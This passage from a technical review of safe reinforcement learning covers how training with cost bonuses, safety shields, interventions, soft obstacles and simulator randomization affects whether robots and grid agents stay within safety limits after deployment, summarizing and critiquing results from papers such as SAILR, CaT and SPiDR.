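Above the limit, P(x) is an ordinary penalty with a fixed rate of κ per unit of cost. Below the limit, P(x) is negative, so the agent receives a bonus. The bonus levels off at κ × a, which stops the agent from giving up the task to become ever safer. With a = 0.5, the incentive to reduce cost further drops to 37 percent of its full strength half a unit below the limit, and to 2 percent two units below it.

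This objective has almost the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrangian weight. Hazra and colleagues state that the solutions are identical, but when κ is larger than the ideal weight, the bonus makes it worthwhile to stop slightly short of the limit. If κ is twice the ideal weight and reward rises steadily with cost, the best policy has a cost about 0.7a below the limit, or 0.35 units when a is 0.5, so the error is small and on the safe side. If κ is too small, the best policy breaks the limit, as it does with a lava penalty of 39.

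The experiments all used a limit of 25, but whether agents stayed within it depended partly on a. On speed-limited robots with a = 0.5, IP3O earned good returns while staying within the limit. In Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a = 0.1, it often violated the constraint but earned high rewards, especially in goal-reaching tasks. On a third set of tasks with a = 1, it complied best overall and gave up a little reward. In a direct test on two of the speed-limited robots, reducing a from 0.5 to 0.1 raised reward and made violations frequent, while increasing it beyond 0.5 did not significantly improve safety.

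### Which requirement the agent is learning

A change to the signal preserves the deployment requirement if the best policy under the new signal is also the best policy that meets the original limit. For each method, this depends on what kind of limit applies at deployment:

| Change in training | When it preserves the requirement | When it replaces the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based terms in the reward | Under any cost limit, if final states have zero potential | If final potentials differ |
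| Potential-based terms in the cost | If the designer shifts the limit to match | If the limit stays put or uses a different discount |
| Large penalty for failure | If the limit is zero and safety is achievable | If the limit allows some cost |
| Ending the episode over the limit | If every episode must meet the limit | If only the average must meet it |
| Survival weighting | If the requirement is a survival probability | If it is a total cost, except in special cases |
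| Raising all cost estimates | Only if the best policy happens to stay the same | If it rules out the best policy that complies |
| Bonus below the limit | Approximately, if the penalty is large enough | If the penalty is too small |

Early termination usually makes the agent too cautious, because it teaches the agent to avoid rare high-cost episodes even when the average cost is within the limit. Survival weighting can make the agent either too cautious or not cautious enough. With both methods, reward can keep rising while the agent learns to meet a requirement other than the deployment limit, so the designer also has to record the original cost over full episodes and compare it with that limit.

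## What happens when protection used in training is removed

An agent learns about a hazard from penalties and early termination only after reaching it. A shield, which checks each action before it takes effect, can prevent the agent from ever reaching the hazard. Removing the shield at deployment is the reverse of relaxing constraints during training. The removal may be unavoidable because the shield may rely on something available only during training, such as heavy computation or human supervision. The agent must then act without the shield near hazards it has never reached.

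### What a shield leaves in the training data

A blocking shield stops an unsafe action without replacing it. It either removes the action from the agent's options before the agent chooses, or cancels the action and leaves the agent where it was. A replacing shield lets the agent choose, then carries out a safer action in place of an unsafe one.

Suppose an agent is facing lava, so that stepping forward is unsafe. What it learns about stepping forward depends on the shield and on what the training program records:

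| Shield | What the data show about stepping forward |
|---|---|
| Blocking, option removed | Nothing |
| Blocking, action cancelled | It gets the agent nowhere |
| Replacing, program records the action carried out | Nothing |
| Replacing, program records the agent's choice | It leads somewhere safe |
| Either type, with a penalty for the unsafe choice | It earns a penalty |

Recording the agent's choice with the outcome of the shield's replacement action is the most misleading option, because walking into lava then looks harmless. But having no data on unsafe actions can also cause trouble. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. If the agent has never stepped towards lava, the neural network's estimate for that step is a guess based on similar situations. Stepping forward usually works well on ordinary floor, so the network may give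 it a high value beside lava too. This error does no harm while the shield is on, but the agent acts on it once the shield is removed.

### Snake without the shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) tested for this problem in a two-player version of Snake. The agent's snake moves through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all its apples before the opponent finishes its own, or by cutting the opponent off and making it crash. For each corridor at the next crossing, the shield calculates the lowest collision probability the agent could still achieve over the next 15 steps. It blocks corridors above a risk threshold, but if all of them are above it, the shield leaves the safest one open.

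The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and one had a strict shield that blocked any corridor with a risk above 1 percent. The other two had what the paper calls informed shields, which also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked corridor, the same penalty as for losing a game. One informed shield used the 1 percent threshold, and the other used a loose threshold of 50 percent. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested each agent's current policy in 1,000 games without a shield.

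During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. In the games without a shield, the agent that had trained without protection earned more reward and had fewer collisions than the shielded agents. This happened both with rewards that encouraged cautious apple-eating and with rewards that encouraged reckless attempts to cut the opponent off. Penalties helped the cautious agent somewhat, since the strict informed shield led to significantly fewer collisions than the other two shields.

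These are the numbers of games that the final reckless agents won out of 1,000:

| Training | Alone | With the strict shield | Wins lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Loose shield with penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because an agent can also lose to an opponent that eats faster. But with the shield on, no agent lost by colliding, so collisions probably caused most of the drop in wins without it. The 1,000 games measure each policy fairly precisely, though they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

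Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learned so little from the penalties because they came too early. An unshielded agent is penalized for the move that causes a crash, but the shield penalizes a choice that might lead to a collision several steps later, which makes the link between action and danger harder to learn. The strict shield also gives the same penalty for a 2 percent risk as for a certain collision. To predict which corridors will be penalized, the agent has to reproduce the result of a 15-step calculation from a picture of the board. It also gets little experience of positions just before a collision, where it most needs to know what to do if it makes a mistake.

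### Switching the shield off gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) removed the shield and let their agents keep learning without it. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent can't observe all the relevant information, such as its exact position or where a patrolling robot is. The shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. It allows an action only if, in every situation that might follow, the agent still has a way to avoid the hazards and reach the goal.

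The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm used in PuddleGrid. Some of them lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. The researchers expected these agents to rely too heavily on it, so they also tried removing it gradually, by lowering the probability that it acts from 1 to 0. When the probability is 0.9, about one unsafe choice in ten goes through, and the agent receives the negative reward for it. The agent can then correct its remaining errors a few at a time.

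These are the numbers of violations, averaged over the six tasks:

| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper labels these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals. An agent without a shield therefore broke the safety rule in about 63 percent of its training episodes, compared with about 0.5 percent for an agent whose shield was gradually removed.

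Even when the shield was removed suddenly, Carr and colleagues' agents had half as many violations as agents that had never had one, whereas in Snake the shielded agents did worse. One reason is that Carr and colleagues gave their agents thousands of episodes to adapt, while the Snake policies were tested without the shield and without further training. Another is that Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents were a weak baseline. They often failed to learn the tasks at all, while the unshielded Snake agent won most of its games. In the Evade task, random actions reached the goal in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with it.

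Removing the shield gradually also relaxes the safety constraints, because it allows violations during training that the shield had prevented. This matters if the agent trains on a physical robot.

### Making rescue costly

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method, SAILR, for agents that will eventually act without a shield. It requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, though the backup doesn't have to be good at the task. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the probability of failure if the backup took over afterwards. It intervenes if

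risk of the proposed action − risk of following the backup now > η,

where η is a threshold. Suppose the backup has a 2 percent chance of failure from the current state, the proposed action would raise that to 7 percent and η is 0.03. The difference is 0.05, so the backup takes over. In a state where even the backup would fail 90 percent of the time, an action with a risk of 91 percent goes ahead. The shield can't help much there, so it leaves the agent free to try something else.

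The backup then guides the real machine to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ends at the intervention with a negative reward. An agent that needs rescue therefore receives the penalty and loses all later reward. If there is always an action that avoids an intervention, the best policy under this record never needs one.

With a penalty of 1, Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's risk when it acts alone:

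risk alone ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ measures how overoptimistic the risk estimates may be, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified problem. If the backup fails 1 percent of the time, σ and η are zero, and ε is 0.02, then the learned policy fails at most 3 percent of the time.

In that example, ε = 0.02 requires almost perfect learning, because returns can reach 100 if rewards can reach 1 per step and γ is 0.99. A shortfall of 1, or 1 percent of the maximum, would make the bound useless because no probability can exceed 1. The threshold η can also make the bound useless. Wagener and colleagues set it to 0.08 in one experiment and 0.2 in another, which adds 8 and 20 to the bound, respectively. For those settings, the evidence that the agents are safe comes from the experiments.

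A simpler inequality from the proof is more useful in practice:

chance of a violation alone ≤ chance of a violation with the shield + chance that the policy triggers the shield.

An episode runs identically with and without the shield until the shield first intervenes. So if a fixed policy has no violations behind the shield and triggers it in 3 percent of episodes, it will have violations in at most 3 percent of episodes without the shield, provided the environment stays the same. A designer can estimate this figure before removing the shield. The true risk may be much lower, since a cautious shield often intervenes when no violation would have occurred.

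### Intervening while there is still a way out

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One robot did a version of Achiam and colleagues' circle task in which the safe zone was narrower than the circle, and its backup policy was to brake. Over ten runs, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns and fewer violations at deployment than the constrained methods tested against them, including CPO. The SAILR versions also had far fewer violations during training.

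The other robot was a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The researchers compared two rules for intervening, with eight runs each. One rule predicted the height at the next time step and intervened if it would fall outside a range slightly narrower than the allowed one. The other planned 16 steps ahead. Agents trained with the one-step rule had no violations in training but were consistently unsafe without intervention, while agents trained with the 16-step rule were consistently safe without it.

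The one-step rule probably intervened too late. If the cheetah is already toppling, every available action may lead to an intervention, as with the car that can no longer stop before the wall. The agent then can't avoid the penalty, but the reward it earned by running fast may outweigh it. Wagener and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which one route earns 1 and then leads to an unavoidable intervention, while the other earns nothing. With a penalty below about 1, the best policy takes the first route, which leads into the hazard when the shield is removed.

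A larger penalty can partly compensate for a poor rule. For the half-cheetah, larger penalties made agents safer once the protection was removed but reduced their return. With the one-step rule, agents learned to be safe only when the penalty was fairly large, while with the 16-step rule any penalty above zero was enough.

Good interventions also depend on accurate predictions. The researchers tested SAILR with a model in which the first robot had half its true mass. When the cost signal registered only actual violations, violations accumulated during training and the agent's behaviour without the shield got worse. A cost that rose as the robot approached the boundary greatly reduced the problem, because the shield then intervened earlier.

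### A teacher that sends the student back

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta and colleagues (2020) gave this task to an automatic teacher. The teacher has a set of interventions that return an endangered student to a safe state, and it learns from earlier students which ones to use at each stage of training. In their frozen-lake experiment, the student must cross a grid to a goal without falling through the ice. Some interventions move it back a short way when it gets too close to danger, and another sends it back to the start.

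The choice of intervention affects what the student practises. If the teacher always sends it back to the start, it spends much of its time repeating the first few moves. If the teacher only moves it back a step, it gets more practice near the ice, but mistakes set it back very little, so it could do well in training by walking carelessly and relying on the teacher. The method prevents this by limiting how often the student may trigger an intervention. A student that meets the limit has therefore learned to stay away from the ice largely by itself. Students that followed the teacher's learned sequence of interventions did better without the teacher than students trained with only one type of intervention.

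Turchetta and colleagues train each student with a constrained algorithm, whereas SAILR can use an ordinary one. Wagener and colleagues also point out that the teacher's method comes with no procedure for constructing the interventions and no guarantee about how well the final policy performs.

### A danger zone the agent kept avoiding

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) tested whether an agent would still avoid a danger zone once nothing kept it out. The agent had to travel between random points outside the zone, a circle of radius 0.4, and many direct routes passed through it. During training, one type of intervention cancelled any move into the zone and left the agent in place. Another instead carried out the safe move the agent rated highest.

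In their method, GCSL-NF, a network estimates the probability that each action will lead to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The method doesn't use a reward. The researchers could also add a negative signal, which set the training target for unsafe moves to zero. They tried the signal alone, each intervention alone, and each intervention with the signal, then switched everything off and ran 5,000 test episodes per setting.

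Almost all versions of GCSL-NF reached the goal accurately and stayed out of the core of the zone, a circle of radius 0.2 that covers a quarter of the zone's area. An agent could still do well on this measure while cutting through the outer part of the zone. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the policy had learned the rule, but not as a formal guarantee of safety.

The good results without the negative signal are surprising, given what happened in Snake. They probably occur because GCSL-NF gives untried actions low estimates by default. At each state the agent has visited, one part of training lowers the estimates for all actions, and another raises the estimate for the action the agent took. A move that the shield always replaces never gets the increase. A cancelled move gets the agent no closer to its goal, so it also tends to appear in failed attempts. GCSL-NF therefore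 penalizes unsafe moves even without the negative signal.

The two older methods that GCSL-NF builds on avoided the core better when the intervention replaced unsafe moves, but they reached the goal less accurately than GCSL-NF. Both did worse when the intervention cancelled unsafe moves.

### When a penalty for needing the shield is enough

The experiments differ in whether needing the shield costs the agent anything and in whether the agent can learn after losing it:

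| Experiment | Cost of needing the shield | Learning after removal | Safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, plain shield | None | No | Worse than without shielded training |
| Snake, informed shields | 100 points per blocked corridor | No | Worse than without shielded training |
| Carr and colleagues, sudden removal | None | Yes | Half the violations of unshielded agents |
| Carr and colleagues, gradual removal | None, but some unsafe actions go through | Yes | Very few violations |
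| SAILR, 16-step rule | A penalty and all later reward | No | Consistently safe |
| SAILR, one-step rule | A penalty and all later reward | No | Consistently unsafe |
| GCSL-NF | A zero target, or a low default estimate | No | Mostly stayed out of the core |

An explicit penalty isn't always necessary, because an agent can also learn from occasional violations or from a method that discourages untried actions. A penalty isn't always enough either, as the Snake results show. The agent could avoid the penalty, because the Snake shield always left one corridor open. But the game continued after each blocked choice, whereas SAILR's agents lost all later reward when they were blocked.

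The Snake agents may not have learned which corridors the shield would block. Könighofer and colleagues could have tested this directly by counting how often the final policies still chose blocked corridors, but they measured only reward and collisions. If an agent still triggers the shield often at the end of training, it has not yet learned to act safely without it, however large the penalty.

### Phasing a shield in

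A designer can also begin with little protection and increase it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) does this because its shield also has to learn about the environment. Its method, latent shielding, trains a network to predict what will happen next and whether it will be unsafe. The shield uses this network to simulate several possible futures for each proposed action, and replaces the action if too many of them are unsafe.

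An untrained prediction network can label every state as unsafe. The shield would then stop the agent from exploring, so the network would never get the data needed to correct its predictions. The researchers therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes of their grid task. They then used it in every third episode through episode 20, every other episode through episode 30, and every episode after that.

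They also lowered the shield's threshold for intervening from 0.5 to 0.125 over the course of training. At first, the shield replaced an action only if at least 11 of the 20 simulated futures were unsafe, and by the end it needed only 3. This resembles a cost-limit curriculum, with the designer tightening the permitted risk as the predictions improve.

Over the first 100 episodes, agents with the gradual introduction consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start. The average numbers of violations on the grid task, over five trained agents, were as follows:

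| Map and agent | Total in training | Per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map, latent shield | 1,262 | 0.30 |
| Fixed map, no shield | 2,306 | 2.25 |
| Changing maps, latent shield | 14,018 | 4.50 |
| Changing maps, no shield | 15,309 | 33.7 |

The learned shield made a large difference in the tests but a smaller one during training, especially on changing maps. A shield that has to learn what is unsafe from violations can't prevent those violations. Agents with a comparison shield that could look ahead in the simulator itself had no violations at any stage, though they earned less reward.

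He et al. replaced the agent's reward with a punishment whenever the shield intervened, so that the policy would learn to rely on the shield less. But they kept the shield on at deployment, so the low test figures don't show how safe the policy would be without it.

### Forgetting hazards

Even an agent that has experienced a hazard can forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) studied agents that learn from a limited memory of recent experience. As these agents get better at avoiding catastrophes, their memory holds fewer examples of them. Updates based on ordinary states can then change the network's estimates for dangerous states, until the agent tries a dangerous action again. Agents kept returning to catastrophic states because of this forgetting, even in toy problems.

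Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, stores dangerous experience separately. The program collects the states that occurred within a few steps of a catastrophe and trains a second network to distinguish them from safe states. This network gives each state a danger score between 0 and 1, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of that score from the target value for the action that led to the state. If the multiple is 10 and the score is 0.8, the target value falls by 8. The multiple starts at zero and rises gradually, so the penalty is small early in training. Agents trained this way solved toy problems in which ordinary agents kept failing, and also did better on several Atari games.

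A shield makes hazards rare from the start of training, so an agent behind one has even fewer catastrophes to remember. Penalties for interventions can serve as reminders, because they return whenever the policy drifts back towards an unsafe action, but they stop when the designer removes the shield. An agent that keeps learning afterwards might slowly become less safe, even if it passed every test at the time of removal. Freezing the policy prevents this forgetting, but it also prevents the agent from adapting to new conditions.

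### Keeping the shield on

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that agents trained behind a shield should keep it at deployment. With the strict shield on, their four reckless agents won between 906 and 925 games out of 1,000, so the way each had trained made little difference. The agent trained behind the plain strict shield would have won only 698 if the shield had failed during use.

A permanent shield needs enough information about the environment to predict danger. In Snake, it needed a model of how the opponent moves. Carr and colleagues' shield needs a model of every possible change in the environment, but not the probability of each one. Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe generates such a model automatically, but only for its own small grids.

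The shield also has to finish its calculations in time. On the Snake map, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took about 3 seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially from there. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend this type of shield only where the agent can safely wait for the shield's result. If the shield looks too few steps ahead, the agent may enter a position where every option is dangerous. Keeping SAILR's 16-step planning for the half-cheetah would take a lot of computation, since each training run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

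Designers can avoid most of this computation by doing the analysis in advance. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network to correct a car's steering when its controller would bring it too close to an obstacle. The method relies on a barrier function, a formula that is positive only in safe states. If the car starts where the formula is positive and every steering command keeps the formula's value from becoming negative, the car never reaches the obstacle.

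In one example, the car must never come within 4 metres of the obstacle's centre. The formula requires a distance of at least 7.7 metres when the car is heading straight for the obstacle, about 4.7 metres when it is driving past, and 4 metres when it is driving away. Before the filter is built, a program checks that a safe steering angle exists at every point on the boundary defined by these distances. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, whichever controller produced them.

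In driving simulations, Ferlez and colleagues' filter reduced collisions by between 99.4 and 100 percent. Controllers trained without it earned 28 percent less reward over the same number of episodes. The proof behind the filter covers a single stationary obstacle and a simplified model of a four-wheeled vehicle with known dimensions, a maximum speed and a limit on its steering angle. It also assumes the car starts in a safe state and correctly measures its distance and direction to the obstacle. The filter changes only the steering, so it can't brake to avoid a collision.

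## Robots and deployment conditions that differ from training

ShieldNN's proof holds only for a car that matches the model the proof assumes. An unshielded policy also depends on the conditions it trained in, but without a proof, nobody has to state them. A policy that ended training within its cost limit may exceed that limit in use if the hazards move, if it runs for longer than its training episodes, or if a real motor responds more slowly than the simulated one.

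### New layouts and longer runs

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of maps and tested them on new ones. Each map was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for touching lava, and either event ended the episode. It could touch lava any number of times during training, but at test time it had one attempt at each map and no longer learned. The researchers counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and any contact with lava as a catastrophe.

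The basic agent used DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It still walked into lava on unseen maps after training to convergence on 1,000 others. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of timing out. Agents that observed the whole board solved more unseen maps than agents that uncovered it as they moved, but had about as many catastrophes.

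Two changes significantly reduced catastrophes, although the paper shows the rates only as curves. The first was averaging the estimates of nine independently trained networks. In one example, an agent using a single network would have stepped into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured a safe move. The second was adding a classifier, trained on the agent's own record of lava contacts, that blocked moves it classified as catastrophic. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier solved fewer test maps than the basic agent, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

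Averaging did not help much in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four training sets ranging from 10 to 200 levels, and combining the five agents' decisions led to about as many catastrophes as using one agent. In CoinRun, the agent commits to a jump several steps before it lands in the lava, whereas in the grids the fatal move comes only one step before. After training on 10 levels, disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, when the agent may already be in mid-air, but it was less useful for predicting one ten steps ahead.

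These experiments used small networks and few maps, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents generalized perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 maps. Later robot studies also had better results. In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation to climb obstacles 20 to 45 centimetres high. The policies then succeeded in 95 percent of simulated trials on obstacles of 25 to 50 centimetres. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated six-wheeled robot to stand up on flat ground. It could also stand up on bumps of up to 5 centimetres and on a 10-degree slope. Both tests made a familiar task somewhat harder, so they don't show how the robots would handle an unfamiliar kind of hazard.

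A policy can also become unsafe in a familiar setting if it simply runs for longer. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole on top of it within about 9 degrees of upright. Training runs lasted 200 steps, and over 200 steps the policy was perfectly safe. Over 1,000 steps, its probability of safety was essentially zero. (The paper defines this as the share of visited states that are safe, but 200 safe steps at the start would keep that share at 20 percent or more. The figure makes more sense as the share of whole runs that stay safe.)

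A policy trained to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps had no reason to leave the pole in a position from which it could keep balancing, because nothing after step 200 affected its training score. A final evaluation of the usual length would have missed this problem. Before each action, Bastani's shield simulated up to 100 steps of a backup policy and allowed the action only if the backup could still stabilize the pole. With the shield, the same policy stayed safe in both the 200-step runs and the longer ones, though the cart travelled less far in the 200-step runs. The shield requires an exact model of how the cart and pole move.

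### What a simulator permits and what it gets wrong

Most of the robots in this section trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) say in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that safe exploration is unimportant there. But the final policy has to work on a real robot, which the simulator models imperfectly.

The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains one policy across many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength. If the designer applies a cost limit to the average over these versions, the policy can still exceed the limit in some of them. Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy has a cost of 2 in half of the versions and 18 in the other half. It meets the limit on average, but a real robot that resembles the second half will incur a cost of 18.

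As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a bound on how much worse the real robot can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × model error.

Model error is how far the simulators' predictions of the next state are from the real robot's next state, averaged over the states visited under the policy. L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and a model error of 0.1, the extra term is 9.9. A policy with a simulated cost of 25 could then have a cost of up to 34.9 on the robot. To guarantee a limit of 25 on hardware, the designer would have to reduce the simulated cost to about 15. A cost-limit curriculum for a real robot should therefore end below the deployment limit, by a margin that depends on the simulator's quality.

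### Obstacles that start soft

Zhuang and colleagues relaxed the simulated physics, rather than a cost limit, to train a low-cost four-legged robot to climb, leap over gaps, crawl under barriers and tilt its body to squeeze through slits. In the first stage of training, the simulated robot could pass through obstacles but was penalized for how much of its body was inside them and how deep. In the second stage, the obstacles were solid and the penalty was removed.

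The researchers multiplied the penalty by the robot's forward speed so that sprinting through obstacles would not reduce the total penalty. Doubling the speed halves the time inside an obstacle but doubles the penalty per second, so the total stays the same. After each episode in the first stage, the program made the obstacles slightly more difficult if the robot had penetrated them little, and slightly easier if it had penetrated them a lot.

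These are the success rates in simulation for policies that received exact measurements of the obstacle, from 100 trials and three training runs:

| Skill | Solid obstacles throughout | Soft obstacles first |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% |
| Leaping | 0% | 82% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% |
| Tilting | 86% | 100% |

An untrained robot that walks into a solid block gets stuck, and changing its gait slightly doesn't get it any further. With a soft block, lifting a leg a little higher reduces the penalty, so the robot can improve gradually. A standard method that rewards robots for reaching unpredictable states also made no progress on climbing or leaping. Soft obstacles may not account for the whole gain, because the same stage also adjusted the difficulty automatically.

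This form of relaxation also makes it easy for a robot to unlearn walking through obstacles, because once the obstacles are solid, trying to do so stops its forward movement and loses it reward. On the RiverGrid detour map, by contrast, the old route kept earning reward after the limit tightened.

Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single policy to imitate the separate skills using only the robot's own sensors, including a depth camera. On a real Unitree A1, it climbed 40-centimetre obstacles and leapt 60-centimetre gaps in 80 percent of trials, and crawled under 20-centimetre barriers in 90 percent. Each figure comes from ten trials, and eight successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 44 to 97 percent. The researchers also capped the motors' torque at 25 newton-metres, so the learned behaviour provided only part of the motors' protection.

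Robots can learn parkour without soft obstacles. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), released within weeks of the soft-obstacle work, avoids its two-stage curriculum, which it describes as complex. It reports jumps onto obstacles twice the robot's height and across gaps twice its length, compared with about 1.5 times for the A1 trained with soft obstacles. *PIE* (2024) says the soft-obstacle method relies on simple geometric descriptions of obstacles, which makes it hard to train robots for terrain that geometry alone can't describe. The systems differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the soft stage.

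### Terminations that become more likely

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, kept the physics and the limits fixed but made violations cheap at first. In their method, each violation gives the learning algorithm a chance of losing all later reward:

chance of termination = p × (size of violation / largest recent violation).

The chance never exceeds p. If the robot violates several constraints at once, the algorithm uses the highest chance. Like the survival weighting of Milosevic and colleagues, the algorithm scales down current and future rewards while the simulated robot keeps moving.

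For hard constraints, such as not hitting the ground with the body or knees, p is always 1. For soft constraints, such as limits on torque and joint speed, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Because each violation is divided by the largest recent one, the constraint also tightens as the largest recent violation shrinks. For example, if the robot exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton-metre early in training, when p is 0.05 and the largest recent violation is 4, the chance of termination is 1.25 percent. Later, when p is 0.25 and the largest recent violation is 1, the chance is 25 percent.

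On flat ground in simulation, agents earned no reward when p was 1 for every constraint or under a rule modelled on the early-termination method of Sun and colleagues, which ends future rewards at any violation. The robot had more than 60 constraint terms, and Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates at least one of them. Their method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 percent for their version of P3O, an existing constrained algorithm.

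They then tested three versions on a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with four trained policies per version and ten attempts per policy at each obstacle. One version rewarded the robot for following speed commands. Another made following them a constraint. The third enforced rules about posture and gait everywhere, while the other two applied them only on flat ground. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of time over the torque limit:

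| Obstacle | Speed as reward | Speed as constraint | Posture rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| High platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

The version with the most constraints was the worst at staying within torque limits. A robot can't keep its body level while climbing a high platform, and policies trained to try may have strained the motors. Removing a constraint that conflicts with the task can therefore improve compliance with the constraints that protect the robot.

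These results support using soft terminations, but they don't show that p has to rise. The experiments include no version with p fixed at 0.05 or 0.25, so a constant soft value might have worked just as well. Motion-capture cameras also tracked the robot's position on a known course, and a computer used that position to work out the shape of the ground around it. The robot might not have this information elsewhere.

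Ishihara and colleagues found that neither the method nor PPO-Lagrangian could teach a different robot, which had six wheels, to stand up. Several of the constraints in that task, including the target pose, applied only at the last time step, which gives the algorithm little guidance before then. Both methods also failed to learn to balance a simple pendulum when its angle counted only at the end.

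Ishihara and colleagues' method used no reward and trained the robot only with constraints whose penalty weights started at zero. The real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried. Their simulations show why a designer has to name every hazard. When they added a rule against touching the floor with the body, contacts fell from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, but the highest joint speed rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second. A further rule against fast leg swings reduced the speed to 1.1, while contacts rose to 1.0 percent. These are averages of only ten runs, so the small changes in contact may be due to chance.

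### Limits that follow the robot's performance

Kim and colleagues did adjust the limits themselves. Their algorithm builds on Interior-point Policy Optimization, which adds a logarithm of the remaining allowance to the objective:

J(π) + (1/t) × log(d − J_C(π)),

where t is a positive setting. As cost approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls ever more steeply and pushes the policy back. Above the limit it is undefined, so an untrained robot with a cost of 40 can't start training under a limit of 5.

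They solve this by setting each limit according to the current policy's performance. For example, the algorithm could start with a limit of 41 and lower it as the cost falls. Keeping the limit close to the current cost also maintains a strong incentive to reduce cost, since an allowance of 1 above the current cost gives ten times as much incentive as an allowance of 10. Unlike the adaptive rule of Tzannetos and colleagues, this formula needs a limit that the policy already meets.

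Kim and colleagues used the method to train controllers with more than ten constraints for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and tested them in simulation and on hardware. They present the method mainly as a way to save engineering work. They used three reward terms and had to adjust only one coefficient between robots, whereas designers often spend months balancing ten or more terms. Their controllers were also safer and performed better than those from an earlier constrained method for legged robots. These results are less direct evidence about relaxation, because they don't separate the benefit of moving limits from the benefit of using constraints at all.

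### Adding caution where simulators disagree

As and colleagues made the requirement stricter in training than at deployment. Their method, SPiDR, runs several versions of the simulator from the same state with the same action and measures how much their predictions differ. It then trains on a higher cost:

training cost = original cost + λ × disagreement,

where disagreement is the variance of the predicted next state, added up over all its components. If λ is 10 and the disagreement is 0.03, the step costs an extra 0.3. The limit stays the same, but the robot uses up some of its allowance whenever it moves in a way that the simulators can't predict reliably, such as stumbling.

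If λ is large enough, the task is feasible and the real robot is sufficiently close to the simulated ones, the final policy provably meets the limit on hardware. In practice, the designer has to choose λ by experiment. The method also can't detect an error that all the simulators share. For instance, if they all leave out the same motor delay, they may make the same wrong prediction and add no extra cost.

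As and colleagues trained policies for a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, then ran them on hardware without further learning. They tested each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines, whereas ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. The Go1 results showed the same pattern with a different learning algorithm.

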